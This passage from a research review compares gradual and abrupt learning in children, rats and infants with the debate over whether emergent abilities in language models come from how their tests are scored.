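A child who moves straight from Rule I to Rule II should go from a score of 1 to a score of 4. Schapiro and McClelland checked this on the two short tests. Of the 54 children who scored 1 on the first test and higher on the second, 31 (57 percent) rose to 2 or 3, between the two peaks. Twenty rose to 4 and three to 5.

The 57 percent is weaker evidence of gradual change than it seems, because children who follow a rule also make slips. In Jansen and van der Maas's statistical model of the second test, a child on Rule II gets each distance item right with a probability of 0.84. The chance of getting all three right is 0.84³, or 0.59, so about four in ten of these children would miss at least one item just by slipping. The pattern of errors is more informative. Thomas and colleagues report that children who got only some distance items right were most likely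 to succeed where the difference in distance was larger, which is what graded sensitivity to distance, rather than random slips, would produce.

The network matches the children less well on the size of their jumps. When it improved from a score of 1, it landed between the peaks in 89 percent of sessions and reached a score of 4 in 11 percent, compared with 37 percent of the children. Eleven children also made a sudden jump only when the difference reached 4 or 5. The network never did so at 4, the largest difference it could represent. Schapiro and McClelland accept that a few children may have changed abruptly, perhaps by adopting an explicit rule, but add that the network occasionally makes large jumps too.

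### The case for rules

A model built from rules can also produce all three patterns. *Modeling developmental transitions on the balance scale task* (van Rijn, van Someren and van der Maas, 2003) simulates a child who either uses distance or ignores it, and who starts to use it when the difference in distance is noticeable enough. Each use makes distance easier to use again. A small boost of this kind leads to the Maxwell pattern, a medium one to hysteresis and a large one to a sudden jump. Schapiro and McClelland point out that nobody had checked whether the model produces these patterns as often as children do.

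Before the extended network appeared, other defenders of rules had criticized network models more broadly. Quinlan, van der Maas, Jansen and colleagues (2007), in *Re-thinking stages of cognitive development*, studied networks that add hidden units as they learn. These networks failed to master torque, and they acquired some of the rules that people use but also others that nobody had seen in people. A network can therefore match children at one step and still be a poor model of how they develop.

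Quinlan and colleagues used latent class analysis to identify the rules. This is a mixture model that sorts learners into groups by their patterns of answers. Shultz and Takane (2007), in *Rule following and rule use in the balance-scale task*, objected that the method tends to find small, unreliable groups that are hard to interpret. They also expected that simple extensions would let the network master torque. Van der Maas, Quinlan and Jansen (2007), in *Towards better computational models of the balance scale task*, answered with simulations in which the method reliably detected small groups. They stressed that networks have trouble with items where the beam stays level.

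Schapiro and McClelland raised a different objection, that the method assumes distinct groups from the start and can give different results under different settings. The 2001 analysis of the children defined the groups separately for each test, and the share of children using Rule II fell from 39 percent on the first short test to 32 percent on the second, although scores had risen. When Schapiro and McClelland applied the first test's definitions to both tests, the share rose from 39 to 50 percent.

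Hofman and colleagues, who include van der Maas and Jansen, later moved towards a compromise. They compared a model with pure rules to a hybrid that also let answers within each group depend on how far apart the torques were. The rule model fitted better for 779 people who took a paper test (BIC 12,152 against 12,315), while the hybrid fitted better for children who played an online game with a time limit, rewards and immediate feedback (9,461 against 9,510). On items where weight and distance conflicted, 36 percent of the paper group responded only to weight, compared with 4 percent of the online group.

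The test conditions may explain the difference, but Hofman and colleagues did not design the study to isolate the effect of those conditions, and the two groups also differed in age and practice. Even so, the results make it hard to argue that children always use rules or that they never do. Researchers still disagree about how many children switch abruptly from Rule I to Rule II, and whether those who do are following an explicit rule.

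### A test that changes the learner

The nine sudden jumps in the control test suggest that answering distance items can itself lead a child to think about distance. Jansen, Raijmakers and Visser tested this with 420 children in *Rule transition on the balance scale task* (2007). Some children answered distance items with growing differences, without feedback. Almost half of those who had started on Rule I used Rule II afterwards, compared with 6 percent of those who saw a control series without feedback. Telling children the correct answers to the distance items made no further difference.

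This makes the hysteresis test harder to interpret. The experimenter wants to move a control variable up and down while nothing else changes the learner. If the first few items teach the child something, the child will do better on the way down than on the way up, whether or not there are two stable states. Lasting learning would also explain the 26 children who switched to correct answers and never switched back.

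In one of Schapiro and McClelland's discarded simulations, the test itself created flags. Instead of adjusting attention, they let the network change its connection strengths during the test, again using its own answers as the correct ones. The network showed hysteresis and sudden jumps, but its scores then fell. The greater distance had been on the same side of the beam in all the earlier distance items, so the network drifted towards picking that side. This bias produced the signs of a stage transition, but it made the network worse at the second short test, where the greater distance was on the other side.

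The follow-up with children also counts against the attention mechanism as a full explanation. Schapiro and McClelland reset the gains to 1 before every session, so nothing their network learns during one test carries over to the next. But children keep at least some of what they gain from such a test. Of 35 children who moved from Rule I to Rule II in the 2007 study, some of them with feedback, 29 still used Rule II two weeks later.

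Psychologists cannot undo what a test has taught a child. They can test each child at only one level of the control variable, but detecting hysteresis requires following the same learner as the variable rises and falls. With a neural network, a tester can reload the same saved copy before every item and compare its answers with those it gives without reloading. If the hysteresis disappears after reloading, it came from the test. Language models need the same check even though their parameters normally stay fixed during testing, because earlier questions and answers in a conversation can affect later answers.

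## How do averaging, sparse testing and thresholds distort a learning curve?

Reloading a saved copy stops a test from changing the learner, but the learning curve can still be misleading because it depends on whom researchers average, when they test and what they count as success. These choices can make a set of jumps look like a smooth curve, or a slow and unsteady change look like a jump. Psychologists have measured these effects in rats, infants and schoolchildren, using records detailed enough to show what a coarser study would have missed.

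### Averages over learners

Suppose 100 learners each go from never solving a problem to always solving it, one on day 1, another on day 2, and so on. On day 30, 30 of them solve it every time and 70 never do, so the group's average is 30 percent. The average rises by one percentage point a day, although each learner always scores either 0 or 100 percent. If instead 5 percent of the learners who still can't solve the problem make the jump each day, the average after t days is 1 − 0.95^t, which climbs quickly at first and then levels off. Many theories of gradual learning predict the same curve for a single learner.

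The psychologist William Estes warned in the 1950s that infinitely many kinds of individual curves can produce the same average curve, as *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* recounts. *Slow or sudden*, a review of learning in animals, traces the complaint back to the 1930s. Researchers still run into the problem. According to *Revisiting Hebb*, the belief that people learn a repeated list gradually rests on data pooled across participants.

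In 2004, Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam examined records of individual animals from several kinds of conditioning experiment, in which an animal learns that a signal predicts something such as food. Responses appeared more abruptly in individual animals than in the group curves. The researchers argued that an animal starts to respond at full strength once its evidence that food is coming passes a decision threshold.

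Harris (2011), in *The acquisition of conditioned responding*, tested this idea on rats. A sound or a light came on for 30 seconds, 20 times a day for 18 days, and a food pellet followed each time. Harris counted how often each rat put its head into the food tray during the signal, and subtracted the count for the 30 seconds before it. The group's average followed a gradual exponential curve almost perfectly (R² = 0.99), but a group of rats that each jumped at a different time could have produced the same curve. Harris therefore fitted a flexible formula to the 360 trials of each of 22 rats:

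R(t) = A(1 − e^(−(t/L)^S))

R is the response on trial t, A is its final level, L sets the delay and S sets the shape. With S = 1 the curve is gradual and steepest at the start, and with a very large S it is almost a step. On average, the fitted curves took 129 trials, more than six days, to climb from 10 to 90 percent of the final level. An alternative formula, in which learning is always gradual but the rat responds only once the learning exceeds a minimum strength, fitted equally well.

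Most of these rats therefore seem to have learned gradually. But the climb took from 7 to 357 trials, so a few rats may have changed abruptly. The individual records were so noisy that both formulas accounted for only about 30 percent of the variation from trial to trial.

Researchers can keep a group average from hiding sudden changes by lining up the learners' records at the point where each one changed. If every learner jumps, the average of the aligned records jumps too. Harris did this with the rats, using an algorithm that finds the most abrupt change in each record, and the average response rose sharply from one trial to the next. Harris then repeated the procedure on simulated rats that learned gradually, with random variation added to their responses, and got nearly the same sharp rise. The algorithm tends to pick a trial where a low count happens to come just before a high one,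 so aligning the records there lines up these chance differences instead of averaging them out. The conservation records that van der Maas and Molenaar lined up at each child's steepest rise could show a false jump for the same reason.

Averaging over tasks hides jumps, just as averaging over learners does. A smooth total score on a test with many tasks is therefore little evidence of whether a learner came to solve any one task suddenly or gradually.

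### The success rate before the last error

Suppes and Ginsberg (1963), in *A Fundamental Property of All-or-None Models*, proposed a test for sudden learning that needs neither a smooth average nor an estimate of when each learner changed. In the all-or-none model, a learner who does not yet know an item guesses correctly with a constant probability p. On each trial there is a constant chance c that the learner learns the item, and from then on every answer is right. If everyone starts out ignorant, the share of correct answers on trial n is

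P(n) = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − c)^(n−1)

With p = 0.5 and c = 0.3, this gives 50, 65, 76 and 83 percent on the first four trials, which looks like gradual learning. But a learner who will still make an error has not yet learned the item, so the success rate before the last error should stay at p, a property called stationarity. If someone learns gradually, that rate should rise. The analysis leaves out the last error itself because that answer is wrong by definition.

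Suppes and Ginsberg applied the test to an experiment in which 29 undergraduates learned to answer "1" or "2" to each of ten pairs of letters. By the seventh trial, 96 percent of all answers were right. But among answers given before a student's last error on a pair, the success rate stayed near 50 percent (χ² = 0.97 with six degrees of freedom, p > 0.95), so the students appear to have gone straight from guessing to knowing on each pair.

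An experiment with children gave a similar result, but it is harder to interpret. Forty-eight first-graders judged whether two small sets of objects were the same, in 56 trials that never repeated a display. Before the last error, their success rate was flat at about 80 percent. Half the displays showed identical sets, so guessing would have produced about 50 percent. The children must therefore have known something before the supposed moment of learning. Starting at 80 percent also left less room for improvement, which made any rise harder to detect.

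Across seven experiments with children, adults and rats, none of 16 stationarity tests showed a significant change. But Suppes and Ginsberg noticed a persistent slight rise, so they reanalyzed the data using Vincent curves. These divide each learner's record before the last error into equal portions, such as quarters, and average each portion across learners. Some of the curves departed significantly from a flat line.

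The two methods can disagree because fast learners drop out of the ordinary analysis early. For example, one learner might climb from 50 to 90 percent correct over 20 trials and then make no more errors, while another makes the same climb over 40 trials. On trial 20 their rates are 90 and 70 percent, an average of 80. On trial 21 only the slow learner is left, and the average falls to about 71, although neither learner has got worse. With many learners dropping out at different times, these falls can cancel out the individual rises. An analysis by trial number can therefore make gradual learners look all-or-none, so a flat line is convincing evidence of all-or-none learning only if the Vincent curve is flat too.

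### Sparse testing

An infant might first stand alone on day 40, stand again on days 43, 44, 47 and 52, and then stand every day from day 55. A researcher who visited only on days 30 and 60 would record a failure and then a success, and would miss the two weeks when the infant stood on some days but not others.

*What Is the Shape of Developmental Change?* (Adolph, Robinson and colleagues, 2008) measured how often this happens. Parents in 11 families filled in a daily checklist of 32 motor skills, such as sitting, crawling and standing, over roughly the first 18 months of life. This produced 261 usable records, each of one skill in one infant. A computer program then deleted days from the records to imitate testing every 2 to 31 days, and filled each gap with the result of the last test before it.

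| Interval between tests | Records that showed a single switch |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 15.7% |
| 7 days | about 59% |
| 1 month | 92.7% |

In the daily records, most skills came and went before they settled, switching between absent and present an average of 13 times. One infant switched 21 times between standing and not standing, while another began to stand one day and stood every day afterwards. When the interval between observations approached two weeks, the two infants' records looked alike.

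Sparse testing also distorted the estimated dates at which skills began. Adolph and colleagues used a rule for onset that gave weight to repeated success over several days. With tests 30 days apart, the estimates were wrong by 15 days on average and by 109 days at most, and 59 percent were too late. Part of the average error arose because the simulation also shuffled days within two-week blocks, which alone shifted the onset by about four days. The bias towards late dates matters for early warning because a tester who waits for the first recorded success will usually find a skill that has been present for some time.

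Infrequent testing can make change look more abrupt than it is when the result is pass or fail, but smoother than it is when the measurement can take any value. Growth charts, for example, show children's height as a smooth curve because researchers traditionally measured it every few months or once a year. Michelle Lampl and colleagues measured infants daily and found that they could grow as much as 1.65 centimetres in one day and then not at all for days or weeks.

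Researchers can't calculate in advance how often to test a learner, as sound engineers can when sampling a recording, because they don't know how briefly the learner will stay in an intermediate state. Adolph and colleagues recommend a coarse survey to find roughly when the change happens, followed by tests at the shortest practical interval, starting well before the apparent onset. Frequent testing matters because researchers usually can't fill in gaps later. Neural networks are an exception if the developer saved enough copies during training, since those copies can be tested afterward. People outside the company who see only the released models can't do this, because releases are also sparse samples.

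Adolph and colleagues suggest that the infants switched between passing and failing because they were working close to their limits, and their best effort met the criterion only on some days. Their underlying ability need not have come and gone. The checklist counted an infant as standing after three seconds without support, so an infant whose balance improves steadily but varies from day to day will alternate between passing and failing for a while, then pass every time. In that case the fixed criterion already distorts the daily record, and monthly tests distort it further.

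### Thresholds and the vocabulary spurt

The vocabulary spurt is the best-studied case of a jump that may come from a threshold. Children say their first words at 8 to 14 months and then add new ones slowly. Many textbooks describe a sudden speed-up when a child can say about 50 words. Psychologists have attributed this to a mental breakthrough, such as the insight that everything has a name.

Researchers usually identified the vocabulary spurt by a threshold. One study required ten new words in two weeks, another required ten new names of objects in three weeks, and Goldfield and Reznick (1990) required ten new words in two and a half weeks. By Goldfield and Reznick's criterion, 13 of 18 children had a spurt.

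Every child must eventually cross a threshold of ten new words in two and a half weeks, or about 0.6 a day, because children know about 60,000 words by the age of 18, which takes an average of nine new words a day. If a child learned 0.1 words a day in the first month, 0.2 in the second, and so on, the rate would never change suddenly, but it would pass the threshold in the sixth month and a researcher would record a spurt. With a threshold of five words, the spurt would come in the third month, and with a threshold of 20, in the twelfth. A child who learns a dozen animal names on a visit to the zoo may also be recorded as having a spurt, even if the child then goes back to the old pace.

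In 2004, Ganger and Brent, in *Reexamining the Vocabulary Spurt*, replaced the threshold with a comparison of two curves. Both give the number of new words per day as a function of x, the number of words that the child already uses. The logistic curve represents a spurt:

rate = a / (1 + e^(−b(x − c)))

The logistic curve rises from a slow rate of word learning to a lasting faster rate, a. The change is centred on a vocabulary of c words, and b determines how sharp it is. A quadratic curve also allows learning to speed up or slow down, but it has no point where the rate changes faster than it does both before and after. Both formulas have three adjustable constants, so neither has an advantage in flexibility. Ganger and Brent counted a child as having a spurt only if c was between 20 and 90 words and the child's data were at least 100 times more probable under the logistic curve than under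 the quadratic.

They fitted both curves to diaries that parents had kept of 20 children, all twins, and found a spurt in four. Because twins might be unusual, they also read the data for 17 of Goldfield and Reznick's children off the published graphs and found a spurt in one. A record of one more child, published by her mother, showed no spurt. In total, five of the 38 children had a spurt, or seven if borderline cases are included.

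The result undermines the claim that nearly all children have a spurt, but it does not establish that the other 33 learned gradually. A child whose data did not clearly favor either curve was counted as having no spurt. Goldfield and Reznick's records had only one value for every two and a half weeks, which often left too few points to tell the curves apart. For one child, the logistic curve accounted for 87 percent of the variation and the quadratic for 71 percent, yet the evidence for the logistic curve did not reach even ten to one. The five positive cases do not establish stage transitions either, because a logistic curve fits an acceleration as well as it fits a stage transition.

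A later method gave a very different count of vocabulary spurts for the same 20 twins. In *A Fresh Look at Vocabulary Spurts*, Dandurand and Shultz (2011) drew a smooth curve through each child's vocabulary and looked for periods when the rate of learning rose significantly and then fell again. Every child had at least one spurt, 17 had more than one, and the average was three. With less smoothing, the average rose to 6.5.

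Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of a spurt. Ganger and Brent required a lasting move to a faster rate, while Dandurand and Shultz required the faster rate to end. The zoo visit could therefore count as a spurt only under the second definition. When Dandurand and Shultz averaged the data from all 20 children, they found only two spurts, which bore little relation to those of any individual child.

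*Testing theories of the vocabulary spurt with monolingual and bilingual infants* (2024) avoids some of this difficulty by testing what makes a spurt come earlier. If a general insight about words sets it off, a bilingual child should speed up in both languages at about the same time. If children need to hear each word often enough, they should speed up first in the language they hear more. The study followed 45 infants aged 16 to 30 months who were learning English, French or both, and measured their vocabularies on 617 occasions in total. Infants with more exposure to a language had earlier spurts in it, and bilingual infants were less likely to show a spurt in their weaker language. These results favour accumulated experience over a sudden insight as the cause of the spurt.

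The same study found a spurt in 76 percent of the infants, but this figure is not directly comparable to Ganger and Brent's 13 percent. It includes every infant who showed a spurt on at least one of several vocabulary scores, such as the score for one language or for both combined, so some infants had several chances to be counted.

Pass marks on language model tests raise the same problem as thresholds for words, and there is a separate dispute about how those tests are scored.

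### Easy and hard items

A child's vocabulary may start growing faster even if nothing about the child changes. McMurray's *Defusing the Childhood Vocabulary Explosion* (2007) simulated a learner that works on 10,000 words at once. Each word gains one point at every time step, and the learner knows a word once its points reach that word's threshold. The thresholds follow a bell curve centred on 4,000, so a few words are easy, many are moderately hard and a few are very hard.

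If the bell curve has a standard deviation of 1,000, a value chosen here for illustration, the learner picks up words at the following rate:

| Time steps | New words |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1,000 | about 13 |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | about 214 |
| 2,000 to 3,000 | about 1,359 |
| 3,000 to 4,000 | about 3,413 |

The learner gains points at the same pace throughout, but it reaches the easy words first, and there are few of them. (McMurray's own figures are 1,481 words in the first 2,600 steps and 3,966 in the next 600. These do not fit a bell curve centred on 4,000, since more than half of the words would be known by step 3,200.)

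Vocabulary growth still accelerated when each new word made the remaining ones slightly harder to learn. It also accelerated when McMurray based word difficulty on how often common English words occur in speech, instead of on a bell curve. Acceleration is therefore no evidence that known words help a child learn new ones, or that the child has gained a new way of learning.

In McMurray's model, vocabulary growth speeds up only while each successive level of difficulty contains more words than the last. If the words were spread evenly from easy to hard, growth would be steady. Dandurand and Shultz cite a rival simulation by Mayor and Plunkett in which vocabulary grows at a steady rate when all words are equally hard and a few occur far more often than the rest. McMurray's model may explain the acceleration in children, but how much of it the model explains depends on how hard real words are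 to learn.

The same arithmetic applies to any test with many items. Suppose 80 of the 100 questions in a test require about the same level of ability, and a model's ability rises by equal amounts from one version to the next. The score will stay low for several versions, climb steeply as the model passes that level because so many questions require it, and then flatten.

A more direct measure of children's skill with words changes gradually. *Continuous developmental changes in word recognition and language learning across early childhood* (Frank, Marchman and colleagues, 2026) combined 26 sets of eye-tracking data on 2,555 children aged six months to six years. In these experiments, a child sees two pictures, such as a ball and a shoe, and hears the name of one. Cameras record how soon the child looks at the right picture and for how long. Older children were faster and more accurate, and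 both measures improved roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of age, so children improved about as much between ages one and two as between two and four.

There was no sign of a sudden change in the second year, when the vocabulary spurt is supposed to happen. But most of this evidence compares different children at different ages, and averaging across children can hide individual jumps. Frank and colleagues also found that each child's performance varied less from trial to trial with age, whereas a stage transition should make it vary more for a while. Averaging could hide that temporary increase too, if it happened at different ages in different children.

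### A checklist for a claimed jump

The following checks can expose many measurement artifacts, and most require only a closer look at existing data. A jump that passes them all may still be an acceleration, so it also needs a test for hysteresis or inaccessibility.

- Plot each learner separately, and each task separately, before looking at any average.
- If someone has lined up the records at their steepest points, do the same with simulated gradual learners whose scores are equally noisy.
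- Where learners answer similar items many times, check whether the success rate before the last error is flat, both by trial number and in equal portions of each learner's record.
- Note how far apart the last test before the jump and the first test after it were, in time, data or model size. Then test in between, and start well before the apparent onset.
- Move the pass mark up and down. A real jump stays in nearly the same place over a wide range of marks, while a gradual change crosses each mark at a different point.
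- Compare the jump with a smooth curve that has as many adjustable constants, and count undecided cases separately from gradual ones.
- Sort the test items by difficulty and look for the jump within each group. If it appears only in the total score, the mix of items may have produced it.

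## Are the jumps in language models' test scores made by the scoring?

Ganger and Brent found no vocabulary spurt in most children once they stopped defining it by a threshold. Most tests of language models also have a threshold, because they mark each answer right or wrong, with no partial credit. Since 2022, researchers have argued about how many of the jumps in models' scores come from this kind of scoring.

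### The 2022 claim

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They wrote that such an ability could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. When they plotted scores against training compute on a logarithmic axis, the typical curve stayed at the level of random guessing for several models and then rose well above it. They called this pattern a phase transition.

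Their main figure shows eight such curves from five families of models. On arithmetic problems with two- and three-digit numbers, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero at every size below 13 billion parameters, as did Google's LaMDA below 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. On Word in Context, another task, even the largest GPT-3 model had failed, and its developers suspected that the network's design was the reason. Google's PaLM later scored above chance with a similar design and 540 billion parameters.

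These curves have few points in the region where they rise. For example, DeepMind trained Chinchilla models with 7 and 70 billion parameters but none in between, and the larger one used about 66 times as much compute. The smaller model scored at chance on MMLU and the larger one scored above it, so a curve of almost any shape could join the two points. Scores also depended on things other than size. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models did not.

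### Breakthrough tasks in BIG-bench

Four of the eight curves came from BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks that 450 researchers built to test language models. *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), written by one of those researchers, reports that scores rose gradually on tasks that depend on knowledge or memory, but jumped at particular model sizes on tasks that have several steps or use brittle metrics.

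The BIG-bench researchers measured how abrupt each curve was with a number called breakthroughness. With the models in order of size and yᵢ as the score of model i, it is

B = ± (highest y − lowest y) / √median((yᵢ − yᵢ₋₁)²)

The sign is positive if the best score comes from a larger model than the worst. Four models that score 10, 27, 43 and 60 percent have a B of about 3, while four that score 10, 11, 12 and 60 have a B of 50.

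The measure is sensitive to gaps between model sizes. Suppose a developer trains three more models, with sizes between those of the last two models in the second example, and they score 24, 36 and 48. The overall rise is the same, but B drops from 50 to about 4. So a high value may mean only that nobody trained models of intermediate size.

### How exact-match scoring can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that the models improve smoothly and that the scoring makes the jumps. Their argument starts from the loss on a single token, the word fragment or digit that a model predicts at each step. If the model gives the correct token a probability of p, then

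p = exp(−loss)

An exact-match test gives a point only if every token in the answer is right. If the answer has L tokens and errors on them are independent, the chance of a point is

accuracy ≈ p^L

When the answer is 10 tokens long (L = 10), a model with a per-token accuracy of p = 0.80 scores 0.11, one with p = 0.95 scores 0.60, and one with p = 0.99 scores 0.90. Raising per-token accuracy by 15 points, from 0.80 to 0.95, therefore raises the score by 49 points, and raising it by only 4 more, to 0.99, adds another 30.

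Suppose the loss halves each time a model becomes ten times larger. The last column gives the average number of wrong tokens, L(1 − p), a more lenient way to score the same answers.

| Relative model size | Loss per token | p | Exact match, p¹⁰ | Wrong tokens out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.20 | 0.0000001 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.0003 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.018 | 3.3 |
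| 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.14 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 1.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.5 |

The first three models look incapable on exact match, although their wrong tokens fall from 8.0 to 3.3. Small tests make this improvement even harder to see. With 50 questions, a tester has a 40 percent chance of seeing no correct answer from the third model, and would need about 3,000 questions to expect one from the second. Besides the metric, Schaeffer and colleagues attribute apparent jumps to having too few test questions and too few large models.

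The assumption of independent errors is false, as they acknowledge. A model that has learned to carry digits will tend to get a whole sum right, and one that hasn't will tend to make several errors at once. The formula is therefore only a rough guide to how a score depends on the length of the answer.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. On six BIG-bench tasks, they found that the loss was already falling at model sizes where the scores were flat. But they doubted that exact-match scoring was the whole explanation, because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tests and under metrics that give partial credit. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that some partial-credit metrics also change abruptly. In their simulations, two common ones, BLEU and ROUGE, fell sharply when the error rate per token rose only slightly.

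### Three tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested GPT-3 models of four sizes on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. For answers of four or five digits, accuracy jumped as the models got larger. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, which is the number of tokens to insert, delete or replace to get the right answer. By this measure, the improvement looked smooth. When they generated more test problems, even the smallest model scored above chance, and accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as p^L, where p is the chance of getting each token right and L is the number of tokens.

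This is good evidence that the small models had some ability that the original scores missed. It is weaker evidence that the ability grows smoothly with model size, because there are only four data points and the two largest models, with 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, differ 26-fold in size. The test could have missed a jump between them.

In their second test, Schaeffer and colleagues looked at BIG-bench as a whole. If jumps came from the models, they should appear under most reasonable metrics, but at most 5 of the 39 preferred metrics showed any. Two metrics accounted for more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities in a list Wei had compiled by hand. These were exact match and a multiple-choice score that gives a point when the model's most probable option is correct. That share would mean little if the same two metrics also scored most of the tasks, so it is more useful to change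 the metric on the same task. Schaeffer and colleagues did this for tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice score jumped, and the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which uses the probabilities the model gives to the options.

They also warned that some jumps may be chance findings, since BIG-bench offers so many combinations of task, metric and model family. (Their figures of 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 families multiply to 88,000 combinations, not the million they give.)

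For the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues produced jumps on purpose in networks that process images. One family of networks compressed and reconstructed photographs, and its average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted only the photographs with an error below a fixed cutoff, the score shot up at a particular size. They also tested networks that classify handwritten characters, giving a point only when a network classified every image in a set correctly, and got similar jumps. These experiments show that scoring can create a jump, but not how many of the published jumps arose this way.

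Schaeffer and colleagues write that some of the claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages, but they say explicitly that they are not claiming language models cannot have emergent abilities. Stanford HAI went further, reporting that the paper could perhaps put the worry about unpredictable abilities to rest.

### Smooth metrics that miss the ability

Jumps on multiple-choice tests are harder to explain with p^L, because the answer is often a single letter. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that the Brier score can improve on such tests without the model learning anything about the questions.

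For each question, the Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. Suppose a test has four options and each is correct equally often. A model that always gives option A a probability of 1 has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that always gives each option 0.25 has a score of 0.75. Neither model can tell right answers from wrong ones, so a smooth fall from 1.5 to 0.75 may mean only that a model has become less overconfident.

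Du and colleagues reread Schaeffer and colleagues' Brier curves with this in mind and concluded that only the largest model did better than a uniform guess on the four tasks. This conclusion assumes that Schaeffer and colleagues had divided the scores by the number of options, which Du's group inferred from how low some of the scores were.

A similar problem affects the probability of the correct answer. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) compares the perplexity of correct and incorrect options on six BIG-bench tasks with breakthroughs. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and it is lower for text to which the model assigns a higher probability. The gap between correct and incorrect options began to widen at the point where accuracy rose. As Du and colleagues point out, the perplexity of the incorrect options had also been falling before that. The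 models had been getting better at predicting text that looks like an answer, whether or not it was correct.

Wei and colleagues saw the same pattern on three multiple-choice tasks, where the probabilities of right and wrong answers moved together at first and separated at about the model size where accuracy rose. A smoothly changing metric is therefore evidence that an ability grows gradually only if it measures that ability, which on a multiple-choice test means preferring correct options to incorrect ones.

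Averaging over questions can also hide progress, even when the measure is continuous. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) sorts the questions in six datasets by difficulty. As models grew, performance on the easiest questions improved, got worse and then improved again, while performance on the hardest got worse before it improved. These opposite trends can cancel out and leave the average flat until both groups improve together.

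### Abilities that appear below a certain loss

Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested saved copies about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch. When they plotted scores on 12 tests against loss instead of model size, the points for different sizes fell on nearly the same curve.

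On eight tests, including one of questions about a given passage, scores improved from the start. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed. These four were MMLU, a similar exam in Chinese, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems. For the two exams, Du and colleagues also compared the probability of the correct option and the Brier score with the values expected from guessing. Both measures became better than guessing only after the loss reached the same threshold.

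If a test has such a threshold, a scaling law gives the model size needed to reach it. Suppose the threshold is a loss of 2.2, the lowest possible loss is 1.7, and a model with 1 billion parameters has a loss of 2.7. If a tenfold larger model halves the distance to the lowest possible loss, the threshold is reached at 10 billion parameters. Smaller models trained on the same amount of data would all score at chance, however carefully the tester measured them.

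This is the best evidence in the dispute that some scores start to rise late for reasons other than a pass-or-fail metric. But Du and colleagues describe the curves as climbing gradually after they bend at the threshold. Models with a slightly lower loss had slightly higher scores, which looks like the start of a continuous change rather than a jump between two stable levels.

Du and colleagues looked at two other model families but could not check the threshold in either, so the evidence for it comes from one set of models and one mixture of text. The value of 2.2 has no meaning for models trained on other text. Du and colleagues also did not test the mathematics problems with a continuous metric, so p^L could still explain the late rise on those problems.

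It is also unclear what the models learn at the threshold. They may be learning to handle the multiple-choice format. Hu and Frank found that the form of a question can hide what small models know, and a model that cannot yet connect the letters A to D with the options will guess on any multiple-choice exam that uses them. Du and colleagues suspect that the threshold comes from the difficulty of the questions instead, because a reading test with a similar format had no threshold. That comparison makes the format a less likely explanation but does not rule it out, since the reading test supplied a passage containing the answer.

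### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since examined how common smooth improvement is and whether abrupt changes still appear under better metrics. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. They counted a task as predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Only 18 tasks, or 39 percent, met this standard.

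Only some of the other 28 tasks showed jumps. Lourie and colleagues classed the rest as tasks where larger models did worse, where scores rose and fell, or where scores were very noisy or had no trend. Their result counts more against the claim that improvement is predictable than against the claim that it is smooth.

The same task could also show different trends in different experiments, so a single irregular curve is weak evidence about the task itself. Scores on a test of common-sense questions rose and fell in one group's experiments but followed a clean trend in another's, where the questions had more answer choices. A reading test seemed to have no trend in one set of models only because the models' losses covered too narrow a range.

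Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, tested whether an abrupt difference remains under a continuous metric. They took a language model with half a billion parameters, reset its last layer at random, and retrained it on a mixture of news and MMLU questions, repeating this 80 times with different random numbers. When MMLU made up 10 percent of the mixture, some of the retrained models scored near zero and the others at 25 percent or above. Their losses on the questions, a continuous metric, also formed two clusters (p < 0.001 against a single cluster), so right-or-wrong marking did not create the gap. But the clusters differed mainly in whether a model had learned to give its answer in the required form, a much simpler skill than the knowledge MMLU is supposed to measure.

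Tests of grammar depend less on answer format. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) follows a model through training and, as Hu and Frank did, compares the probabilities it gives to a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one. The difference between the logarithms of these probabilities is a continuous measure of the grammatical skill being tested. For most grammatical rules, this difference grew over the same stretch of training as accuracy did, while the model's overall loss fell smoothly. The scoring therefore did not produce the timing of the improvement, although the improvement may have been an acceleration rather than a jump.

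The review *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes that choosing metrics carefully removes some of the irregularity in scores but not all of it. A second review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), likewise accepts that metrics explain some reported jumps, but points to others in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and inside networks during training. According to this review, it is an open question which changes in behaviour reflect a change in a model's internal mechanisms.

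### When only success counts

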